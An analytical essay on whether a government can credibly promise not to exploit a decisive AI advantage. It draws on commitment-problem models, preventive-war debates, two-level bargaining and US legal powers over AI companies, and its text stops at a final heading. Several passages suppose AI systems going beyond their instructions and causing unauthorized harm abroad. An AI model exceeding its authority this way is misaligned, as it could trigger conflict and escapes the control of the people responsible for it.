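# Whether a Government Can Bind the Firms and AI Systems That Would Hold Its Advantage

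## Why is a government's promise of future restraint hard to believe?

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when a promise fails because both sides know that the party making it will later have reason and power to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Several researchers have recently applied it to artificial intelligence, asking what happens if one state, usually the United States, gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals without serious risk of retaliation.

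Nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. A rival that thinks it might be has reason to act before another state gains one, and may consider preventive war, an attack meant to stop a state from becoming too strong. The leading state would therefore like to promise restraint, which here means not using a decisive advantage to threaten another state's survival or sovereignty. This promise is hard to believe because the state must make it while it is still vulnerable and keep it once it no longer is.

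### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight. War destroys things, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both do better by agreeing on that outcome without fighting. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute something that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield. Each can expect 40 a year from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both.

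Fearon gives two main answers. One is that leaders misjudge each other because they hide their strength or determination to help them bargain. The other is that a bargain may fail because nobody can enforce it, even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do.

Suppose both states in the example expect that from next year one of them will have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting will then be worth 64 a year to this rising state (80 percent of 80), so it will accept nothing less, and the declining state will get at most 36. A war today would give the declining state 40. The rising state would gladly promise to go on accepting 50, since it does not want to be attacked while it is weak. But next year it will be able to insist on 64, and no court or police force stands above the two states to hold it to its promise. The rising state could hand over the whole 100 this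 year, but the declining state will still attack if it cares enough about the years after that.

The example follows the model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*. Write d for the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ for the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning. For states that put enough weight on the future, war follows whenever Δ × (1 − d) is larger than d. With d at one fifth, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points, and the example has a rise of 30. Powell found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, wars in which striking first is a large advantage, and wars over strategic territory. In each, power shifts so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot offer enough today to make up for what it will demand tomorrow. A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme shift of this kind. If it took an evenly matched state to near-certain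 victory, then by the same formula its rival would prefer war now even if the war destroyed almost a third of the prize.

In this account, a declining state fears the settlement it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion or think its rival wicked. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise that it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn to a more aggressive policy whatever its leaders had intended. He does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of the future made them more willing to risk that it would not.

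Fearon also noted that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their neighbors make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI would be to share the technology or hold back from building it. A strategy of restraint is different, because the leading state keeps its lead and asks others to accept it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the fullest account of what that strategy would require, with a focus on the United States. Patell and Guest are researchers at two policy institutes, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

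### The rival's decision

Let p be the chance, as the rival sees it, that the leading state will exploit its advantage, L the loss the rival would then suffer, and C the loss it would suffer from a preventive war. The rival attacks if p × L is larger than C, or equivalently, if p is larger than C/L.

If the rival would lose 100 by being exploited (L) and 20 by fighting (C), it fights when it puts the chance of exploitation above 20 percent. At 25 percent, it expects to lose 25 by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it fights. If some act of reassurance lowers its estimate to 15 percent, it expects to lose only 15 by waiting, so it waits. So the rival doesn't have to believe the promise fully, only enough to put the chance of exploitation below 20 percent.

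Patell and Guest think restraint is more workable than it first appears, mainly because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to crush others. If the rival puts the chances of these at 60, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the one before, the combined chance is 15 percent, which is too low to lead to war. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until the balance is restored.

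By the same arithmetic, the reassurance could fade. Once the rival becomes certain that the technology works and that the United States has it, p rises to 50 percent, even if the rival's view of American intentions has not changed.

The rule rests on two simplifications. The first is that an attack would work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the other side's program, and the danger afterwards were otherwise unchanged, the threshold in the example would double to 40 percent. The second is that the leading state acts as a single decision-maker, which is doubtful if companies, agencies or AI systems can use the capability themselves.

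### What a promise can signal

Patell and Guest model the promise as a game between two states. State A is on course for a decisive advantage. A is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, in which case it would gain G. Only A knows which it is. A first sends a signal of restraint, which lowers its own payoff by m. B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by C, or waits. If B waits, A obtains its advantage and either exploits it, so that B loses L, or leaves B alone.

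The signal could help by letting B learn which kind of state it faces, if only a restrained state would be willing to send it. It could also help by making exploitation worse for A than restraint, whatever kind of state A is. Which of these is possible depends on when A bears the loss the signal involves.

| What happens | Aggressive A's payoff if m is a sunk cost | Aggressive A's payoff if m ties its hands |
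|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −C − m | −C |
| B waits, A exploits its advantage | G − m | G − m |
| B waits, A keeps its promise | −m | 0 |

A sunk cost is one that A pays whatever it does later, such as money already spent on research into making AI systems follow published rules. In this game, such spending is worthless as evidence of sincerity, though it looks convincing. Once A has its advantage, the money is gone whether A exploits B or spares it, so exploiting B still leaves A better off by exactly G, however large m was.

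B also can't infer A's character from the payment. Suppose war would cost A 20 and G is 80. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 100, because peace now also brings it the 80 later. The aggressive state will therefore pay any price that the restrained state would. In an ordinary crisis, a state that mobilizes its troops at great expense may show that it cares more about the issue than a bluffer would. Here, the aggressive state, which B most needs to identify, has the strongest motive to pay for a delay.

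Tying hands means arranging to suffer a penalty, m, for breaking a promise. Keeping the promise gives A 0 and breaking it gives G − m, so an aggressive A keeps its promise only if m is at least G. If G is 80, the penalty must be at least 80. With a large enough penalty, both kinds of state will send the signal, and B will wait. B never learns which kind of state A is, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds will keep the promise.

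Patell and Guest found one condition under which hand-tying also reveals whether a state is aggressive, though it is a strange basis for policy. The aggressive state must be so worried about others catching up that it would rather fight a war at once than hold an advantage it cannot use. Such a state would refuse a sufficiently large penalty, and the refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

They also consider installments, which A pays regardless of its conduct, and deposits, which A gets back if it behaves. Installments fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A deposit works like a tied hand and must be at least as large as G, but it has the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish A afterwards.

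### Power shift and type shift

The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this requirement is hard to meet.

Patell and Guest call one reason the power shift problem. For a promise to be believable, the penalty for breaking it has to seem large to a state that already has the advantage, but having the advantage changes how much the penalty matters. A public pledge, the usual way of tying a government's hands, works because people at home and abroad get angry when a leader breaks his word. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seems to have profited. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state that dominates everyone has little need of those dealings. Patell and Guest think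 the penalty would still matter somewhat, since a country might well prefer being admired and rich to being feared, but they doubt it would be enough without other measures.

Deposits have the same problem. If advanced AI brings very fast economic growth, a sum that would be painful to lose today could be trivial by the time the promise is tested. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest depositing things that growth does not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. They also suggest that the United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state with overwhelming military power might take its deposit back, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

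The other difficulty, type shift, is that a state's character can change. Signalling models usually assume it is fixed, but governments change hands, and the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. Let p now be the chance that a state sincerely restrained today will have become aggressive by the time it holds the advantage. The rival's rule is the same as before, and with the earlier numbers it will tolerate at most a 20 percent chance of such a change. The rival could therefore know the present government's intentions perfectly and still attack.

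The two difficulties are connected. If the penalty exceeded the gain from dominance for any government that might come to power, even an aggressive one would keep the promise. A change of government undermines the promise when the penalty is too small, or when later leaders value dominance more than anyone expected. No one can measure the gain from dominance in advance, so a rival has good reason to suspect that the penalty will prove too small. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives rivals fresh evidence about intentions as officials come and go. They also discuss removing the option of domination, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to take part. This would avoid the need to set the right penalty, but it runs into unsolved technical problems.

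They conclude, cautiously, that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them, restraint would be hard to make credible and might take both major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. If rivals are unsure about these points, several modest measures together might be enough. How much to worry therefore depends a good deal on how close rivals already are to attacking.

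### How likely is preventive war over AI?

Opinions on this differ widely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the alarmed case in *The Manhattan Trap*. Their argument starts from two assumptions: superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and understand this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, above all because the technology might undermine its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can win the race themselves.

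They think the attack could fall short of all-out war. A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories, and bet that both sides would want to keep the fighting limited. Expecting a limited war lowers C in the rival's rule, so a smaller fear is enough to justify an attack. Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

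Preventive sabotage is a milder version of the same idea. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states should expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They call this situation "mutually assured AI malfunction" and modeled the proposal on nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assess it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

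Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette and three co-authors at RAND, an American research organization, at the skeptical end. Their 2025 article, according to its title, covers six ways AI could cause the next big war and why it probably won't. Fearon is also a skeptic. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AI will not allow a state to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one blow or to build a perfect defense against them. The task is enormously complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other means of delivery. If he is right, even a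 state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would not face the disaster it is supposed to forestall.

Much of this dispute is about the premise of a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume it for the sake of argument, to show people who favor a race what their own beliefs imply. Fearon denies that the advantage is likely. One can accept both positions and conclude that a preventive war would be a rational response to such a threat, but that the threat probably does not exist.

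That isn't fully reassuring, because governments can attack over dangers that aren't real. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that governments act on what they believe, so the fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is a fantasy. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out to identify the variables that drive the risk. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND paper with almost the same title found that the odds of a preventive attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. Advisers therefore face an awkward choice, because persuading a government to take powerful AI more seriously may also make it more willing to attack over it.

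Scholars disagree about how far preventive motives explain past wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that preventive motives rarely cause a war without some other quarrel. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers have sometimes lashed out when they feared being subjugated.

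The skeptics seem to have the stronger case on full-scale war, at least while nuclear forces remain as hard to destroy as Fearon thinks, because an open attack on a nuclear power makes C very high. Their case is weaker for sabotage or a limited strike that the attacker expects to get away with. In those cases, the rule can favor attack even if the rival thinks domination is unlikely.

### Who holds the lead

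In late 2026 the most capable AI models belong to private American companies, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, with the government as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

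A lead of some months is not a decisive strategic advantage, but it could become one if more capable AI speeds up the development of its successors and the gap widens quickly. In Powell's model, a shift this large and rapid causes bargaining to fail. If Chinese companies keep pace, there is less to fear and more time to negotiate. Patell and Guest's game has one American player, who both makes the promise and holds the power to break it. In the United States today, the government could make the promise, but a handful of companies hold the technology.

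## How does it change the problem if others hold the advantage?

If private companies hold the technology, a rival faces two dangers. The government may decide to exploit its lead and obtain the capability from a company, or a company may seriously harm the rival without the government deciding to. Security agencies and AI systems could pose the same dangers, so "holder" here means any company, agency or AI system that possesses or can use the capability.

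The head of a company or agency could cause unauthorized harm deliberately, by acting on his own view of the national interest. Harm could also come from carelessness, if someone steals a model or an AI system goes beyond its instructions. The government may be sincere in its promise and may even be trying to prevent the harm.

Pledges and deposits do little about this danger, because they give a government reasons to keep its word but give none to a company that loses nothing when the promise is broken.

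Each new holder could do harm, but it could also protect the rival. A government that needs a company's model has to get it from the company, which may refuse.

### Involuntary defection

Political scientists have studied governments that make promises they can't carry out at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They bargain with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, government agencies and interest groups at the other, and a deal has to be accepted at both.

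Putnam calls the domestic stage ratification, by which he means any process, including a formal vote, that a country needs to endorse an agreement or carry it out. Ratification fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity program that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. The process doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution gave the armed forces a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

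A government defects voluntarily when it breaks an agreement because it would rather not keep it, as in the commitment problem. Its defection is involuntary if it meant to keep the agreement but could not make those at home comply. For example, American negotiators agreed in the trade talks of the 1960s to abolish a method of valuing certain imports that kept duties high, but Congress did not ratify the change. Similarly, Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon in a textile dispute.

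Fear of such a failure can be enough to prevent a deal. According to Putnam, a key obstacle to economic coordination in 1985–87 was the German worry that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut its budget deficit, however good its intentions. A reputation for honesty does not ease this worry, because the doubt is about the government's ability to keep its promise.

Putnam's main example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, is more encouraging. President Carter promised to end price controls on American oil, although Congress had blocked that policy for years. The Americans worked to persuade the others that domestic politics limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver what he did promise. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted. He then kept his promise by administrative decision, bypassing the opposition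 in Congress.

A government that follows this example would promise only what it has the power to ensure. For AI, that could mean promising that the state will not use a decisive advantage against its rivals, without promising anything about its companies. The narrower promise is easier to keep, but it leaves rivals exposed to the companies and anyone else it doesn't cover.

The domestic groups in Putnam's cases mostly break agreements by withholding something, such as a vote or their cooperation, and the other side often finds out before it has given up much. A holder of powerful AI, by contrast, could break a promise of restraint by acting, and the rival might find out only after it had passed up its chance to attack.

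A rival may also be unable to tell whether a defection was voluntary. Putnam warned that a negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A president who wanted to cripple a rival could quietly encourage a company to do it and then condemn the company.

It is hard to design a penalty when a company can act without its government's permission. Suppose that the United States has deposited AI chips in another country, and an American company then attacks the rival without permission. If the agreement excuses unauthorized acts, an aggressive government could order an attack and claim that it was unauthorized. If the host seizes the chips whatever the government intended, the government loses them over an attack it may have tried to stop. Seizing them regardless of intent seems better for the rival, which can't observe intentions, and it would give the government a strong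 motive to police its companies. It would also make the government less willing to offer the deposit.

A negotiator who can say that his legislature would never accept a proposal may get better terms, a point Putnam takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A government might therefore understate its control over its companies to win a looser obligation. The rival would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and if it did, it would have less reason to trust the government's promise.

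Putnam also noted that negotiators who knew exactly what their own side would accept would never propose a deal it would reject. Involuntary defection therefore depends on uncertainty about what those at home will accept, and later formal versions of the two-level game support him. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection of case studies, applies the framework to a range of negotiations. With AI the uncertainty may be unusually large, because a government may not know what its companies' newest systems can do, let alone what they will do.

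### Veto players and spoilers

If one unreliable party at home weakens a promise, several might weaken it more. The closest evidence comes from research on civil wars, which often involve more than two sides. The political scientist George Tsebelis made "veto player" the standard term for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham applied the idea to armed groups that must approve a settlement before a war can end.

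He argued that wars with more veto players last longer because fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone, each group knows less about the others' strength and intentions, alliances shift during the talks, and every group is tempted to hold out for better terms.

Cunningham tested the argument on monthly data and later extended it in a book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which covers more than 200 wars since the Second World War and compares the negotiations in Rwanda and Burundi. In the chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, Cunningham (2012) finds that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Peace also tends to be shorter after wars with many veto players.

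Divisions within one side also matter. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. She argues that division makes it harder for a movement to commit itself and for its opponent to know what it wants. This is closer to the AI case, where the doubt is whether one party to a bargain can speak for everyone on its side.

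The numbers themselves don't apply to companies, because rebel groups are armed and have political aims, whereas companies mostly want to make money and operate under a working legal system. Weak states may also produce both many rebel groups and long wars, in which case the number of groups would explain less of a war's length than it seems to.

A company's veto can work for or against the rival, depending on what it blocks. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Each company whose cooperation the government needs could then veto this part of the promise, and a rival would want as few of these vetoes as possible.

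The rival would like each company to be able to stop the government from breaking its promise. Each company has this veto only if the government needs all of them. If any one of three companies could supply the capability, none can stop the government alone, because it can go to another.

A holder can wreck a settlement even without a veto. Stephen Stedman, who studies peace processes, uses the word "spoilers" for leaders who think a peace threatens their interests and use violence to undermine it. A company with a dangerous enough system could do as much damage without intending to undermine the settlement.

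### A formula for several holders

A simple formula can combine the two dangers. It is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers serve only to show how the parts fit together. Let g be the chance that the government chooses to exploit its lead, s the chance that it can then get the capability, and u each holder's chance of doing unauthorized harm. If all these events are independent of one another,

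P(breach) = 1 − (1 − g × s) × the product of (1 − u) over all holders.

The government exploits its lead with probability g × s, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − g × s. Multiplying this by each holder's chance of doing no harm gives the chance that nothing goes wrong, and P(breach) is 1 minus that product.

Suppose g is 10 percent in every case, and the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of a breach is above 15 percent. That threshold is the rival's loss from a war divided by its loss from exploitation.

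| Who holds the capability | s | u for each holder | P(breach) | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | 1 | 0.02 | 0.118 | waits |
| Three companies, any of which is enough | 0.875 | 0.03 | 0.167 | attacks |
| One company, which may refuse | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.079 | waits |
| One company, which the state can compel | 1 | 0.03 | 0.127 | waits |

A state project always gives the government access, and the example assumes that the state guards its systems slightly better than companies do. If the government can't compel the companies, each one refuses half the time. With three companies, the government fails only if all three refuse, which happens one time in eight, so s is 0.875.

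Only the three companies provoke an attack. The government is almost as likely to get what it wants from them as from its own project, although each company refuses half the time. Something could also go wrong at any of the three companies without the government's involvement. The two dangers are about equal, at 8.75 percent from the government and 8.7 percent from the companies.

If there is only one company, a legal power to compel it raises the chance of a breach from 7.9 to 12.7 percent. If there are three, the same power raises the chance only from 16.7 to 17.9 percent, because when one company refuses, the government can nearly always find another willing to fill the order, so the refusal doesn't protect the rival.

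Even if the government were completely trustworthy (g = 0), the three companies would still leave a risk of 8.7 percent. If each company's chance of doing unauthorized harm were a little above 5 percent, the total would pass 15 percent, and the rival would attack the state despite trusting its government completely.

The result for three companies depends on the assumption that they guard their systems less well than the state project does. If they guarded them equally well, with u at 2 percent, the chance of a breach would be 14.1 percent and the rival would wait. The example therefore can't establish that private ownership is more dangerous than state ownership, since that also depends on many other things.

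The formula also treats every breach as equally bad. A company's unauthorized act might hurt the rival badly without threatening its survival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the government exploited its lead, 40 if a company acted without authorization, and 15 if there were a war. With three companies, its expected loss from waiting is about 12, which is less than the loss from a war, so it doesn't attack.

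Several holders would also be harder to disable than one. If a strike had an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each of three companies, it would have only about a 51 percent chance of disabling them all. A rival that failed to disable one would still face a company with the capability, along with an aggrieved government. Dispersing the technology can therefore make a breach more likely while making a preventive attack less attractive.

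### What the independence assumption hides

The formula multiplies the chances together, which unrealistically assumes that each company's conduct is independent of the others'. Companies that build similar systems with similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes, and the same spies may be trying to break into all of them.

If the three companies' failures always happened together, their combined chance of doing harm would be 3 percent instead of 8.7, and the chance of a breach would fall to 11.5 percent. Refusals may be linked too. If all three companies took the same view of a government request, the government could no longer turn to another company when one refused, and s would drop to 0.5. With both kinds of linkage, the chance of a breach is 7.9 percent, the same as with one company that may refuse. For a given set of individual risks, then, assuming independence tends to overstate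 the danger from several holders.

It can also hide danger, because s must be the chance that a government already set on exploitation could get the capability. Such a government would probably be willing to threaten companies, replace uncooperative suppliers or change the law, so a rival would underestimate s if it judged by how freely companies turn down the present government.

A crisis might raise several of the numbers at once. A frightened government is more likely to consider using its advantage, and companies under pressure to deliver are more likely to cut corners. If g rose to 20 percent and each company's u to 5 percent, the chance of a breach with three companies would be 29 percent. A rival deciding during the crisis whether to attack would then find the estimates it made in calmer times of little use.

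### The objection that private ownership matters little

Patell and Guest expect readers to object that they focus on the US government when companies are building the technology. They give three reasons to think this matters less than it seems.

Governments can buy technology from firms they don't own. Defense contractors already make many of the US military's systems, and the Defense Department has also made awards to AI companies. China's government has also encouraged its military to work more closely with civilian firms. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined the Chinese military's AI contracts and found that suppliers reporting no state ownership had won the most.

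Patell and Guest also think the government and the companies may become more closely tied as the technology becomes more important. Their last reason is that a rival may believe the ties are close even if they aren't.

They base this last point on Xiao's dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), which examines how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, was a London laboratory owned by Google's American parent company. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated AlphaGo's effect with a synthetic control, a statistical method that builds a comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected cases. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo appeared. Xiao also concluded from reading the texts that Chinese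 military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power.

This is good evidence that a rival may not draw a sharp line between a company's capability and a state's, but weaker evidence about whether it thinks the state controls the company. A rival can think that a brilliant company makes its country stronger without thinking that the government could order the company to do anything. Publications also record what military researchers wrote about, which may differ from what China's leaders believed. Researchers who want funding have a reason to stress what foreigners can do.

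Even so, the argument seems right about the danger that the government will decide to exploit its lead. If the state can buy the capability, or could soon compel companies to provide it, s is close to 1. If the rival wrongly believes that s is close to 1, a company's real willingness to refuse does not reassure it. With a single company that may refuse, the actual risk would be 7.9 percent, but the rival would estimate it at 12.7 percent.

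The reply leaves out unauthorized harm. When the US Air Force buys a bomber, the manufacturer doesn't normally keep a fleet of its own. An AI company that sells to the military usually continues to run and improve its models and sell them to other customers. Government contracts alone do little to reduce the chance that one of these systems does harm abroad.

A rival's belief that the state controls the companies could even make unauthorized harm more dangerous. If Chinese officials regarded an American company as an arm of the US government, they would probably take an attack by its AI systems for a deliberate American attack. They would doubt the US government's truthful claim that it had not known about the attack.

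The same gap affects many of Patell and Guest's proposals. They suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and tightening the rules on when presidents must tell it about covert action. American law defines covert action as something the US government does, so a company acting by itself would fall outside those rules. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but this would leave the companies' executives in place.

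The proposed deposit of chips would need the companies' help even to get started. Private companies own most of the advanced AI chips in the United States, so the government would have to buy chips, requisition them or persuade the owners to put them at risk to back someone else's promise.

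## How far can the US government bind its AI companies?

A president who promised restraint to a foreign government would need legal power over the companies that hold the technology. No federal statute requires a license to develop frontier AI models, so he would have to rely mostly on powers that Congress created for other purposes. These range from setting the terms on which agencies buy software to seizing a company.

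### Buying and testing

The government's mildest power is choosing what it buys, so an agency can turn away a supplier that won't accept its terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract with his department permit "any lawful use." A president could also tell agencies to buy only models that met some standard of restraint.

A contract, however, binds only the company that signs it and covers only the product sold, so the developer can sell a different version to everyone else. The First Amendment also limits the conditions the government can set. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving its money to adopt its opinions.

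Voluntary testing gives the government information but no control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to submit. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree (Fortune, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

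A company that declined would not break any rule. Foreign governments also could not read the terms, because the administration had still not published the framework on September 9, when a group of advocates used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it.

### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

Export controls bind a company whether or not it agrees. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Congress exempted most of these licensing and control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, so companies find them hard to fight.

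The department can also drop a control quickly. In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights, or trained parameters, of the most capable closed models. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

These controls don't govern what a company does with its own model in the United States. They also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely, so they mostly don't apply to a developer that releases open weights.

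Developers could also argue that code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule requiring a license to export encryption code. A panel of appeals judges agreed with him in 1999, but their court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court held that code is speech but that the government may still regulate what the code does. It is still unsettled whether the speech argument would protect model weights, but the 2001 approach seems to fit them better, since people use weights to run a system and hardly ever read them.

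The Defense Production Act of 1950 is stronger. It lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

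Congress wrote the Defense Production Act with goods like steel and ships in mind. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its limits on use are regular terms of sale, and that a model retrained to government specifications is a product it doesn't supply. The government could reply that the limits are company policy rather than terms of sale, and that it is ordering an existing model without them. Courts have not settled these questions.

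Compulsion may also damage what the government wants to control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, imagines the government forcing such a company to hand over a model and then retrain it. In this scenario, the model falls behind its competitors within a quarter, key researchers leave, and the company loses its place at the frontier.

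The scenario is invented, and jhallard offers no legal analysis, but researchers can indeed leave easily, because California doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. This should give a rival little comfort, since a government that meant to exploit its lead might need the model only once.

### Licensing and seizure

Congress could require companies to get a license before training or releasing certain models, just as it has required licenses for civilian nuclear reactors since 1954. It hasn't done so. Representative Jay Obernolte has circulated a discussion draft of a federal AI statute, *The Great American AI Act*, but the draft has no legal force. Developers could also object to a license requirement on free-speech grounds, and their objections would be strongest if the license depended on the opinions a model expresses.

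States have acted before the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar aims, and Illinois has a measure called SB 315. These laws mostly concern disclosure and safety, and states don't conduct foreign policy. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

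Seizing a company is the most drastic step, and the main precedent went against the president. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure.

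Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test. A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

Congress could therefore authorize the seizure of an AI developer, and it may already have done so in part. A section of the 1948 draft law allows the president to take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It is doubtful that a data center or a set of model weights would count as a plant.

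The Fifth Amendment's takings clause would add a cost, because the government must pay fair compensation for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that such property can include trade secrets. Buying out a leading developer could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Copying its model might cost less, since the company would keep the original, but a court would have to decide how much the lost secrecy was worth.

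### Treaties, executive agreements and pledges

Under American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it on his own authority or with simple majorities in both houses of Congress. A political pledge is not legally binding.

Even a treaty may have no effect on a private company. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans sentenced to death that they could ask their consulates for help, and ruled that American courts must review their cases. The United States had agreed in the United Nations Charter to comply with such rulings, and President George W. Bush told state courts to obey, but Texas refused.

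In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It read the Charter as a commitment to future action by the political branches, which courts could not enforce without a statute. It also held that the president could not make that commitment domestic law on his own. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which in Putnam's terms was an involuntary defection by the United States.

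If a treaty said only that the United States would ensure that its AI companies respected other countries' sovereignty, courts would probably find that the companies had no enforceable duty until Congress passed a statute.

Executive agreements can sometimes bind companies directly. To free the American hostages in Iran, President Carter agreed in January 1981 to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, largely because Congress had long allowed presidents to settle such claims. Presidents have no comparable history of telling companies what software they may build.

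A later president can also withdraw from an agreement. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as political commitments and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump withdrew on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

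A treaty would have been only somewhat safer. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. When senators sued over Carter's decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

A statute lasts longer because a president can't repeal it, though he can enforce it weakly. The most durable promise American law allows would therefore be a treaty combined with a statute that places duties on the companies.

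### Anthropic and the Department of War

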